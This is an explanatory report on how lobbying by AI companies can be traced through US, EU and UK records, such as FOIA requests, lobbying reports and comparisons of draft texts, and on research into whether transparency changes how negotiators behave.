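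One lawsuit over AI policy moved unusually fast. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, requested records from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. It argued that it was not an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The group sued in September, and in December a judge ruled that the Act applied. The following June, the same judge ruled that the commission also had to open its meetings to the public. De Capitani's three EU cases took between 27 and 35 months from request to judgment. This comparison makes the American system look somewhat faster than it is, because the first ruling decided only whether the Act applied, not whether the commission could withhold particular papers.

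### What the Act leaves out

Congress exempted itself from the Freedom of Information Act, so the Act does not cover a senator's emails with an AI company, a committee's unpublished drafts or the notes of staff who negotiate a bill.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Act also excludes the President's immediate personal staff and any unit whose only function is to advise and assist the President. The White House Office is therefore exempt, but the Office of Science and Technology Policy is covered, although both are part of the President's executive office. In 2025 the Office of Science and Technology Policy published more than 10,000 public comments on the administration's AI plans, including those of AI companies, without a lawsuit.

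Under the Presidential Records Act as written, the public can request White House records starting five years after an administration ends, though a president can restrict some of them for up to 12 years. The current administration's records will open to requests in January 2034 at the earliest.

### Who has to file a lobbying report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes registration a legal duty, whereas in the EU it is a condition for getting a meeting. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a company must register if it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An employee counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over any three months. An outside lobbying firm must register separately for each client that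 pays it more than $3,500 a quarter.

Lobbying reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, and nobody can grant an extension. The amount reported is a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, which is much more precise than the bands in the EU register.

A "lobbying contact" is a communication with a covered official, a group including members of Congress and their staff, the President, White House staff, the heads of departments and political appointees. Most career civil servants are not covered, even senior ones. If a company's engineer persuades a career scientist at the Commerce Department to change a test for dangerous models, the conversation is not a lobbying contact, but the Freedom of Information Act would cover any emails between them.

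The 20% rule also hides the names of the most influential people. The guidance gives the example of a chief executive who flies to Washington to meet an official about a contract. The company must include the plane ticket and part of the executive's salary in its total but does not have to name the executive.

The two congressional officers who publish the guidance can check reports and ask questions but cannot enforce the law. The US Attorney's Office in Washington enforces it, and a violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000.

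### Anthropic's report, line by line

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a *Lobbying Report* (2026) on 20 July 2026, the deadline. The spending figure below comes from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

| Line | What Anthropic reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Period | April to June 2026 | The dates of contacts |
| 13. Expenses | $1.97 million | Any breakdown by bill or subject |
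| 15. Issue areas | Seven, including computers, defence, energy and labour | |
| 16. Specific issues | Nine general topics and 16 named measures | What Anthropic wanted |
| 17. Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office, Commerce, Treasury | The members or officials |
| 18. Lobbyists | Seven people | Anyone below the 20% threshold |

Line 16 is the most useful. The 16 measures are 14 bills, a rule on exports of AI chips and the 2027 federal budget. One entry is the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on children's use of AI chatbots, followed by the words "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". Those words add nothing, since the whole bill is about AI. The entry doesn't show whether Anthropic asked senators to pass the bill, weaken it or drop it.

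Under the guidance, a bill number alone is not enough, because a reader should be able to tell from the report which issue the client cared about. The sample answer in the guidance names the relevant part of a long spending bill. Anthropic's wording works reasonably well for the annual defence bill, where AI is one subject among hundreds, but not for a bill that is entirely about AI.

Readers who know Anthropic's public positions can fill in some of the gaps. The company has long argued for stricter controls on chip exports to China, so these readers can guess what it wanted from the export bills on the list. They could not do the same for a company that rarely takes public positions.

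Anthropic lists "DOW procurement", meaning purchases by the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Yet line 17 does not include that department, and the report does not show why. Anthropic may have discussed the subject only with Congress and the White House, or its talks with the department may have been with career officials or otherwise outside the definition of lobbying.

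A company has to report a lobbyist's previous government jobs only when it first lists that person. The empty column therefore doesn't show whether the seven lobbyists had any, and a reader has to find the earlier report to check.

OpenAI disclosed much less. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000 in spending, four lobbyists, and topics such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright". It names no bills, although the law requires bill numbers when the lobbying concerns a bill. OpenAI may have discussed only general policy, but that would be surprising, since Congress spent part of that quarter debating whether to block state AI laws.

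### How much AI companies spend

The amounts below come from company reports, either directly or through the Revolving Door Project, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Stan, Quartz (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The Revolving Door Project is critical of corporate influence, and POGO, the Project On Government Oversight, is a watchdog group.

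| Companies | Quarter | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First, 2026 | $1.02 million |
| Anthropic | First, 2026 | $1.6 million |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Second, 2026 | $3.17 million |
| Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Second, 2026 | $21.25 million |
| Meta | Third, 2026 | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Third, 2026 | $7.5 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Older technology companies still spend much more, but their combined total barely changed between the first and second quarters.

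These figures are not fully consistent. POGO puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia 23% above the second quarter's, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. But Stan's figures imply less than $5.2 million, because Anthropic spent more than Nvidia. Double counting may explain the difference, because companies and the outside firms they hire both report the same fees, as they do in the EU register.

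Estimates for the whole industry are rougher still. Lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% in a year, according to a Bloomberg Government analysis cited in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). More than 100 organisations had hired lobbyists for the first time. But a lobbying report, like an entry in the EU register, gives one amount for all subjects, so the share spent on AI is unknown. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) partly avoids this problem by looking for cases where lobbyists reported working on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles.

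Totals also do not show whether the pressure was for or against regulation. Anthropic has spent heavily to support candidates who favour safety rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that wants AI regulation, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is therefore wrong as a general claim.

### Election spending

That support does not appear in Anthropic's quarterly lobbying reports. Companies can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, which campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Some non-profit groups also spend money on elections but do not have to disclose most of their donors.

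AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to both kinds of groups before the November 2026 elections, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on election spending. By comparison, POGO counted about $37 million in lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia since the start of 2024. Quartz had reported in July that the industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs, but that figure may include money promised but not yet given.

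The largest groups disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Leading the Future, which supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, while Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who want safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that aim to block state AI rules.

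Anthropic also set up a committee that can give directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it and can each contribute up to $5,000 per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Election filings often show which side a donor is on better than lobbying reports do, because the donor has chosen a group with a known agenda. But the filings don't show the donor's position on individual provisions of a bill.

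### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

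The best account of the Accord's origin relies on an unnamed source, not on a record. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about the Accord at a state dinner the week before the signing. If this is right, the Accord went from idea to signature in little more than a week.

No records request could have kept up with that. Someone who filed one with Commerce on 30 September, the day after the signing, would have been due an answer by 29 October, or by 13 November with the extension. They might have received emails between the companies and Commerce officials, if Commerce was involved. Records held only by the White House Office would be unavailable until 2034.

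The lobbying reports for that quarter were due on 20 October, three weeks after the signing. They can confirm that a company contacted the White House between July and September. But Meta would not have to name Zuckerberg in its report unless he spent at least a fifth of his time lobbying, and no company had to say what it wanted the Accord to contain. The White House has no legal duty to publish its visitor logs. So outsiders can establish who signed and what they promised, but they have to rely on journalists' sources to learn who proposed the terms and whether anyone asked for binding ones.

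An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can check them for cybersecurity risks. Revolving Door Project says that OpenAI collaborated with the White House on the order. A lobbying report could show that OpenAI contacted the White House that quarter, but not whether it helped write the order.

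### The frontier AI bills before Congress

Three proposals to regulate the most capable AI models were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

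The basic facts about introduced bills are much easier to find than those about a trilogue. Congress publishes each bill with its sponsors' names, and later its amendments and recorded votes. Anyone can compare two published versions to see what changed. The reasons for the changes are harder to find because the offices that write the bills are exempt from records requests. However, all three proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, so a requester could ask the department for any letters companies sent it about the proposals.

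Anthropic's second-quarter report lists none of the three. That does not show that the company ignored them, because the sponsors may not have put them forward yet, and the report has a general entry for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards". Such an entry can easily cover a discussion draft without naming it, because a draft has no bill number. However, Anthropic did list another measure by name without a number, the AI National Security Safeguards Act.

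Lobbying reports also come late. Companies have until 20 January 2027 to report their lobbying from October to December, but this Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Readers will see who lobbied on the bills in those months only after the bills have died or become law. The reports could still help them follow the next attempt, since sponsors often reintroduce a bill with much the same text.

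### California's SB 53

State records can be better than federal ones. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Companies that lobby in California file quarterly reports listing the bills they lobbied on and what they paid. Like the federal reports, these omit the company's position on each bill. The report for July to September 2025 was also not due until the end of October, a month after the signing.

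The legislature fills part of this gap by publishing bill analyses that list the organisations that have registered support or opposition. A reader can use the lobbying report to see who paid for lobbying and the analysis to see which side they were on. A separate state law lets people request some legislative records, although it exempts much of the members' correspondence.

The most detailed evidence came from the companies. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. In August 2025 OpenAI published a letter to Newsom, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lobbying reports do not contain requests this specific. California's records law exempts correspondence with the governor, so the public could read the letter only because OpenAI chose to release it.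 A company that expects its request to look bad can keep it private.

An outsider can therefore find out who lobbied on SB 53, which side many of them took, and at least one change OpenAI wanted. What the companies told the governor's staff in private remains unknown.

### Compared with the EU and Britain

| | United States (federal) | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Right to request lawmakers' papers | No | Yes, from the Parliament and the Council |
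| Right to request the chief executive's papers | Not from the White House Office while the President is in office | Yes, from the Commission president and her cabinet |
| What a court can do | Order release | Annul the refusal |
| Lobbying totals | Quarterly, to the nearest $10,000 | Yearly, in bands |
| Lists of meetings with lobbyists | No general duty | Commissioners, Commission managers and members of Parliament |

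The American system is better for tracking spending on lobbying, while the EU's is better for finding out who met whom. Only the EU gives outsiders a legal claim to the papers that legislators exchange. Combining records from both systems may reveal more about a company active in both places. For example, an American report could show that the company lobbied on a bill about model testing, and the minutes of a Commission meeting that month might show what it thinks of such tests.

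Britain has parts of both systems. Its Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments and both Houses of Parliament, though not individual members, and gives them 20 working days to reply. Departments can withhold papers about policy they are still developing, but only if the public interest favours secrecy. Unlike the European Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner can order them to release information, and either side can appeal to a tribunal. In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used the Act to obtain the technology secretary's conversations with ChatGPT. Departments also publish quarterly lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, though the stated purpose can be as vague as "to discuss AI". The lobbying register is much weaker, covering only consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. It lists the clients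 but not the subject or the fee. An AI company that sends its own staff to see a minister does not have to register.

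## Tracing lobbying demands into the legal text

Lobbying reports and meeting lists can show that a company had access to lawmakers, but not whether it got what it wanted. To find out, campaigners and journalists obtain a lobbying paper, work out when it was sent, and compare its wording with drafts of the law from before and after that date. Then they check who met whom between those drafts.

The dates matter as much as the wording. If a draft from before the lobbying paper already contains the change, that paper can't have caused it. Matches also vary a lot in how close they are, so it helps to grade them:

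- Copied wording: the law repeats distinctive phrases that two drafters would be unlikely to choose independently.
- Same aim: the law makes the specific change that the lobbyist asked for, but in other words.
- Mere agreement: the law goes in the direction the lobbyist wanted, without making that specific change.

Even copied wording shows only where the words came from, not whether the lobbying changed the outcome. Officials may already have wanted the change and taken convenient wording from whoever offered it. Several groups may also have asked for the same thing, so that the result would have been the same without any one of them. Comparisons also tend to leave out the demands that failed. If a trade association asked for 40 changes and got four, a report that listed only those four would make the association look very powerful, even though its other 36 demands failed.

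### The data-centre clause

The closest match comes from energy law, not AI law. A 2023 EU directive requires larger data centres to publish figures such as energy and water use, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission then had to write a more detailed regulation on reporting these figures to an EU database.

The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), dated 11 December 2023, would let the public see the figures in the database only as national and EU totals. It had no rule on what officials should do if someone requested the figures for a particular data centre.

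The lobby group DigitalEurope warned in its *Response to the public consultation on a reporting scheme for data centres* (2024), sent on 15 January, that competitors and campaign groups could get the figures through access requests. It proposed a new paragraph to prevent this and a recital to justify it. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an article for the journalists' group Investigate Europe, that Microsoft proposed the same paragraph. The European Commission adopted the final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), on 14 March.

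| What DigitalEurope asked for | What the regulation says | Match |
|---|---|---|
| "shall keep confidential all information and key performance indicators" | "shall keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres" | Copied wording |
| Treat the figures as "affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners" | "affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners" | Copied wording |
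| Leniency for operators who lack some of the data | In the first report, operators may omit some figures for technical reasons | Same aim |
| Keep the sustainability indicators calculated from the figures confidential too | The confidentiality clause does not mention them | None |
| Erase the figures within two years | No such duty | None |
| Stop collecting the floor area of computer rooms | Operators must still report it | None |

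The copied passage is longer than the table shows, with more than 20 identical words in a row. The officials must have read what they copied, because they corrected the directive's number, which DigitalEurope had got wrong in its proposed recital. They also left out the sustainability indicators. The recital is weaker evidence than the paragraph, since part of it only restates the directive, which two drafters could easily have done in similar words.

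"We reject the accusation of ad verbatim copy-pasting of industry lobbying", a Commission spokeswoman said in AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with the two texts. An unnamed EU official gave Schmidt and Joyner a better defence, saying that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal and that the Commission had adopted a text reflecting the many comments it received.

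The official is partly right, because the December draft already kept individual figures out of the public database. But the clause also requires officials to treat every data centre's figures as commercially sensitive, instead of checking whether granting each request would do real harm or serve an overriding public interest. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that this could breach EU transparency rules, including the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

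Microsoft told the journalists that it supports greater transparency "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope did not respond.

The German internet industry association eco (2024) had a similar worry, complaining two days after DigitalEurope's submission that the draft did not make clear which figures were confidential. It also wanted all operators to have until May 2026 to report, but the first reports were due in September 2024.

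National governments may also have asked for confidentiality. The European Commission met their experts on 15 December and 17 January. In the explanatory memorandum in its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024), the Commission says that it changed the text after comments from governments and stakeholders, but does not say whose comments led to which change.

The two identical submissions also don't show who wrote the clause first. Corporate Europe Observatory and AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* calls Microsoft the Commission's "ghostwriter", but DigitalEurope may have drafted the text for its members, or Microsoft may have drafted it for DigitalEurope. A footnote in DigitalEurope's paper records that two members, Danfoss and Siemens, opposed dropping some of the indicators, but it records no dissent on confidentiality.

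It is therefore clear enough where the wording came from, but not why the Commission accepted it. The minutes of the December meeting would help most. If governments were already asking for confidentiality then, the industry may have supplied only the wording. If nobody raised it until January, the case for industry influence would be much stronger. The Commission's internal drafts from January to March 2024, with officials' comments, could show who decided to insert the clause and why.

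Finding this match does not require an access request, since DigitalEurope's paper is on its website. Even so, the investigation came out more than two years after the Commission adopted the regulation. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that thirty-five members of the European Parliament then asked the Commission to delete the clause. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* that the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports announced a complaint under the Aarhus Convention in September 2026.

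### OpenAI's 2022 paper

In September 2022 OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper on the AI Act. *TIME* obtained it from the Commission through access requests and published it on 20 June 2023 with an article by Perrigo (2023), *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The first trilogue had taken place only six days earlier, so negotiators could still have changed the law in response.

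OpenAI's main worry was that the Act would treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. One proposed amendment would have made a system high-risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI recommended deleting the amendment, and Parliament's text of June 2023 did not contain it. This counts as the same aim, and no higher grade is possible because a deletion leaves no wording to compare.

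Parliament instead gave "foundation models", meaning powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company supported this new category. This shows only that OpenAI agreed with the category, because the article contains no evidence that the company had proposed it.

The paper also argued that using AI to draft job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to check, should not count as high-risk. Parliament's text later included an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The exemption again shares the paper's aim, but it covers far more than job descriptions and exams.

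OpenAI made at least one more request, to let companies update their systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first. The article does not report the outcome.

Parliament's version, which Perrigo describes as the final text, then went through six months of trilogues. The main result seems to have survived them, because the adopted Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models.

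A bigger problem is that OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, while the comparison is with Parliament's text. The Commission's records cover two meetings. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told officials they feared the Act would count general-purpose systems as high-risk. In March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. These records support the claim that OpenAI lobbied the Commission, but they don't show contact with the members of Parliament who left out the amendment. Those members could have heard the same arguments from Microsoft and Google, which had also lobbied for lighter duties on companies that build general-purpose systems.

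OpenAI replied that it had written the paper "at the request of policymakers in the E.U." and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then. If officials did ask for it, part of the paper might not count as lobbying under the EU register's rules, which exempt replies to specific requests for expertise. But a recommendation to scrap an amendment goes well beyond supplying expertise. Perrigo quotes no official reply from the Commission, only an unnamed source there who said that OpenAI's staff had not explained in June 2022 what good regulation would look like.

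Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". The amendment was removed, as OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI's request may not have been the cause. To find out, an outsider would need the drafts that Parliament's rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs exchanged between September 2022 and June 2023, and any messages they received from OpenAI. A draft with comments from the political groups could show who wanted the amendment removed. There may be no record of why they wanted this, since Parliament has maintained that nobody has to take minutes when rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs meet.

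### The Digital Omnibus comparison

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) applies the method to the whole Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 that covered data protection as well as the AI Act. It compares the proposed changes with demands from companies and trade associations. The demands on the AI Act come from responses to a Commission consultation, so anyone can check them without an access request.

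| Demand on the AI Act | Commission's proposal | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Dot Europe: a provider that has justified why its system is not high-risk "should not be required to register its system" | Delete Article 49(2), which requires this registration | Same aim |
| DigitalEurope: "Abolish the mandatory registration of AI systems" | The same deletion | Mere agreement |
| DigitalEurope: delay high-risk duties "until at least 12 months after relevant harmonised standards are published" | Delay them by almost a year and a half | Same aim |
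| Meta: "pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act | The same delay, for only part of the Act | Mere agreement |
| Google: allow the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias "across all AI systems" | Providers "may exceptionally process special categories of personal data" | Same aim, if the proposal covers all systems |

None of these matches involves copied wording. The closest is with a demand from Dot Europe, an association whose members include large tech companies. The AI Act lets companies decide for themselves that certain systems are not high-risk, but it required them to register those systems in a public database. Dot Europe objected to that requirement, citing the article, and the Commission proposed deleting the relevant paragraph. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration for every AI system, so it got only a small part of what it asked for.

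The delay is weaker evidence of lobbying influence, even though it was a central industry demand. The harmonised standards were late, and the Commission gave this as a reason in its proposal. DigitalEurope tied its demand to the same problem. The Commission might well have proposed a delay even if no company had asked for one.

On sensitive data, the groups say that the proposal extends an exception from high-risk systems to all AI systems. But the passage they quote applies only "in relation to high-risk AI systems", so readers must read the rest of the proposed article to check the claim. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, made almost the same request as Google, so even an exact match between Google's request and the proposal would not show which of them had persuaded the Commission.

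The groups also list meetings, but some took place after the Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, too late to have influenced it. They report that Meta met four far-right members of Parliament in the week of 8 December, mostly with the Omnibus on the agenda. Those meetings could have influenced Parliament's amendments, which the comparison does not cover.

It also stops before the trilogues, so some of the companies' apparent successes may not be in the law that took effect in July 2026, and the companies may have won other changes later. The delay to the high-risk duties did stay in the law.

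Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published no replies from the companies or the Commission. To test their conclusion, a researcher would need the Commission's internal reasons for each change and its drafts from before and after the consultation. If a draft from before the consultation already deleted Article 49(2), the consultation responses could not have caused the deletion, although earlier lobbying could have. Any unregistered emails from that period have probably been deleted from the Commission's mailboxes.

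### The report on the Code of Practice

In their April 2025 report, the same two groups accused large tech companies of lobbying to weaken the Code of Practice. They concluded that the companies had structural advantages "from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The Commission disputed the report.

This conclusion is about access, so it can't be tested by comparing a demand with a text. A company with good access may still get none of its wording into the Code. The report also came out before the experts finished drafting, so it could not compare any demand with the final wording.

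Someone could still make that comparison, and it should be easier than for a law negotiated in trilogues, because the Commission holds the feedback forms on all three drafts. For example, one passage seems to exempt some companies from keeping information on their models' energy use. A researcher could find the first version that contains this passage, then read the feedback forms on the previous version.

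If one company's form contains the same unusual phrases, the experts probably copied them. If a dozen companies asked for an exemption in their own words, it would be hard to credit any one of them. If no form mentions the exemption, the experts may have thought of it themselves, or somebody may have suggested it in a workshop or a private conversation. The workshop minutes could help show whether it was suggested there, but a private conversation may have left no record.

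## Whether disclosure changes the rules

Campaigners and journalists who dig out negotiating papers usually want to improve the rules as well as record how they were made. They expect lawmakers to write better rules when outsiders can see what they are doing. Disclosure might change the text of a law or how negotiators and lobbyists behave, including in later talks. It might also raise or lower public trust in the result.

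These effects can occur separately. A negotiator who expects her notes to become public may prepare better for meetings and still agree to the same text. The best research is about behaviour, probably because it is easier to count speeches than to work out how a law would have been worded if nobody had leaked a draft.

### Why an effect on the text is hard to measure

Simply comparing laws whose drafts leaked with laws whose drafts did not can't show whether the leaks changed the laws. Drafts tend to leak when a law is controversial, and controversial laws probably change more during negotiations anyway.

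Separating the two would require choosing at random which documents to release. Parliament could, for example, publish the four-column documents for a random half of its laws during the talks and withhold the others until the end. Researchers could then check whether lobbyists got less of what they wanted in the laws whose documents were published early, or whether those laws took longer to agree.

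Parliament released the tables for the last two AI Omnibus trilogues after ministers had cast the final vote, so the release cannot have changed that law. It could still affect the next one, because negotiators who expect publication may act differently from the start. Comparing drafts would not reveal this effect if, for example, an official dropped an embarrassing exemption before writing it down.

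### What theory predicts

The basic argument for openness is that people work harder when others can judge their work. Economists call this the discipline effect. A rapporteur who knows that voters will see every concession has more reason to study the file and to refuse a favour she could not defend in public.

The main argument against openness is that it encourages posturing, or taking a tough position to impress an audience. In the model in *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004), members of the public are unsure whether their negotiator shares their views. When they can watch the talks, the negotiator may refuse a reasonable offer to prove loyalty. In this model, openness keeps negotiators closer to what their public wants but makes the talks more likely to fail.

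Fingleton and Raith, in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, get a similar result when the audience is unsure of the negotiator's skill instead. When the audience can watch the bargaining, unskilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look skilled, which makes delay or disagreement more likely.

Openness can also make people conform. Someone who is unsure of their judgement may agree with the group to avoid going on record as the only person who got it wrong. Negotiators may also do the hard bargaining somewhere else. According to the political scientists Hagemann and Franchino, Daniel Naurin's 2007 book on lobbying in the EU found that publicity made negotiations less efficient, because politicians feared that their dealings with lobbyists would become public.

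Hagemann and Franchino (2016), in *Transparency vs efficiency?*, disagree that openness generally hinders agreement. In their model, one government in the Council asks the others for an amendment and threatens to block the bill without it. The others cannot tell whether it means the threat or is bluffing and would accept the bill anyway.

As an invented example, suppose 80% of the governments that might make such a threat would be bluffing. For the others, the bill is worth 10 points as it stands, 6 with the amendment and nothing if it fails. For a bluffer, the bill is worth 10 points with the amendment and 6 without, and drafting the amendment takes away 1 point. A bluffer also damages its reputation by making a false threat in public. It loses 1 point if it only talks to the press, but 4 if an official record contains its position.

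| | Press statements only | Official records |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffers who ask for the amendment | 37.5% | None |
| Requests that the others reject | Half | None |
| Chance that the bill fails | 10% | 0% |

When bluffing carries little penalty, the other governments protect themselves by rejecting half of the requests. But one government in five is serious and blocks the bill if refused, so the bill fails one time in ten. With official records, a bluffer loses 4 points for a false threat and can gain only 3, after drafting is deducted. So only serious governments make requests, and the others accept them because they know this.

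The records prevent failures here only because bluffing is so common. If fewer than 60% of the governments were bluffers, the others would accept every request rather than risk losing the bill. The records would still stop the bluffing.

The two sides therefore agree that backing down from a public position is embarrassing, but they disagree about when this matters most. Openness helps if embarrassment stops a government from taking a false position, but does harm if embarrassment stops it from giving up a position it has already taken.

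Hagemann and Franchino accept that the harm is a real risk when the parties are far apart on an important subject, each has a veto and the public is watching. No single government could veto the AI Act or the AI Omnibus, because a qualified majority was enough. In a trilogue, however, Parliament and the Council can each block the law. Their model is therefore more reassuring about talks among governments than about trilogues.

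### An experiment in Vietnam

The most rigorous test of publicity took place in Vietnam's National Assembly. Malesky, Schuler and Tran worked with VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, to publicise what members did (*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, 2012). They randomly chose 144 members and gave each a web page with a profile, transcripts and a scorecard, which the newspaper updated daily during the session in mid-2010. The scorecard counted the member's speeches and questions, including questions critical of the government. Another 318 members had no page and served as the control group.

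The pages received 1.3 million views in their first four months. But on average they had no detectable effect on how often members spoke, asked questions or criticised the government, compared with the members' own earlier records.

The results differed where more people had internet subscriptions. At a subscription rate of about 8%, the level in Vietnam's two major cities, members with pages asked significantly fewer questions, and their direct criticism of ministers was more than 12% below the control group's. The researchers explain this by saying that a one-party government can tolerate criticism in a closed room but fears it in front of a large audience.

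Members with pages were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011, mainly because officials did not renominate them or moved them to districts that were harder to win. The researchers found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages.

The drop in criticism is weaker evidence than the average result. The typical subscription rate was about 1.3%, so the drop depends on a few provinces with the highest rates, during a single session. *Sunshine works*, a World Bank working paper by Anderson, disputes the study.

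This does not show that openness would silence members of the European Parliament, who face competitive elections. In Uganda, where elections are more competitive than in Vietnam, a pilot study found that members who received similar scorecards were 50% more likely to participate in later sessions, according to Malesky and colleagues.

Here too, publicity influences the people it exposes through whoever can reward or punish them. Few voters follow a trilogue, so a rapporteur may worry more about her political group, her national party or a large employer at home, any of which might want her to be less strict about AI safety.

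Another difference is that the Vietnamese pages made it easier to find speeches already in public transcripts, while a four-column document would reveal offers that negotiators had made in private.

### Transcripts from the US central bank

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, is more like a trilogue in that it meets behind closed doors. Since the 1970s, staff had taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. Under pressure from Congress, the central bank agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later extended the policy to new transcripts.

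FOMC members neither chose nor expected the change, so it works roughly like an experiment. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used software to sort the words spoken at the meetings into topics, and compared the four years before the change with the four years after.

In the part of the meeting about interest-rate policy, the average member's number of statements fell by almost 16%, from 6.3 to about 5.3. Members also spoke for longer and used more figures. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". He was partly right, since the meetings became more scripted.

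Other things changed around 1993 too, including the economy and how staff edited the transcripts. The researchers therefore also compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more.

The researchers found evidence of both discipline and conformity. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers began to use more numbers and cover more topics. Their use of numbers rose by about half of the previous average relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the central bank. In the policy discussion that followed, newcomers made fewer statements, asked fewer questions and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a made-up event in October 1990, they found no similar pattern.

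To find out which effect was stronger, Hansen and colleagues measured whether other members later discussed the topics that a newcomer had raised. By this measure, newcomers became more influential, including on Greenspan. They conclude that the gain from better preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity. This seems reasonable, but the study shows only that newcomers had more influence on the discussion, not that the committee set better interest rates.

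The most useful result for trilogues is that publication changed behaviour even with a five-year delay. Emilio De Capitani usually gets trilogue tables within weeks or months, so negotiators on the next AI law should expect outsiders to read theirs. His requests may do some good, then, even when the tables arrive too late to change the law they cover.

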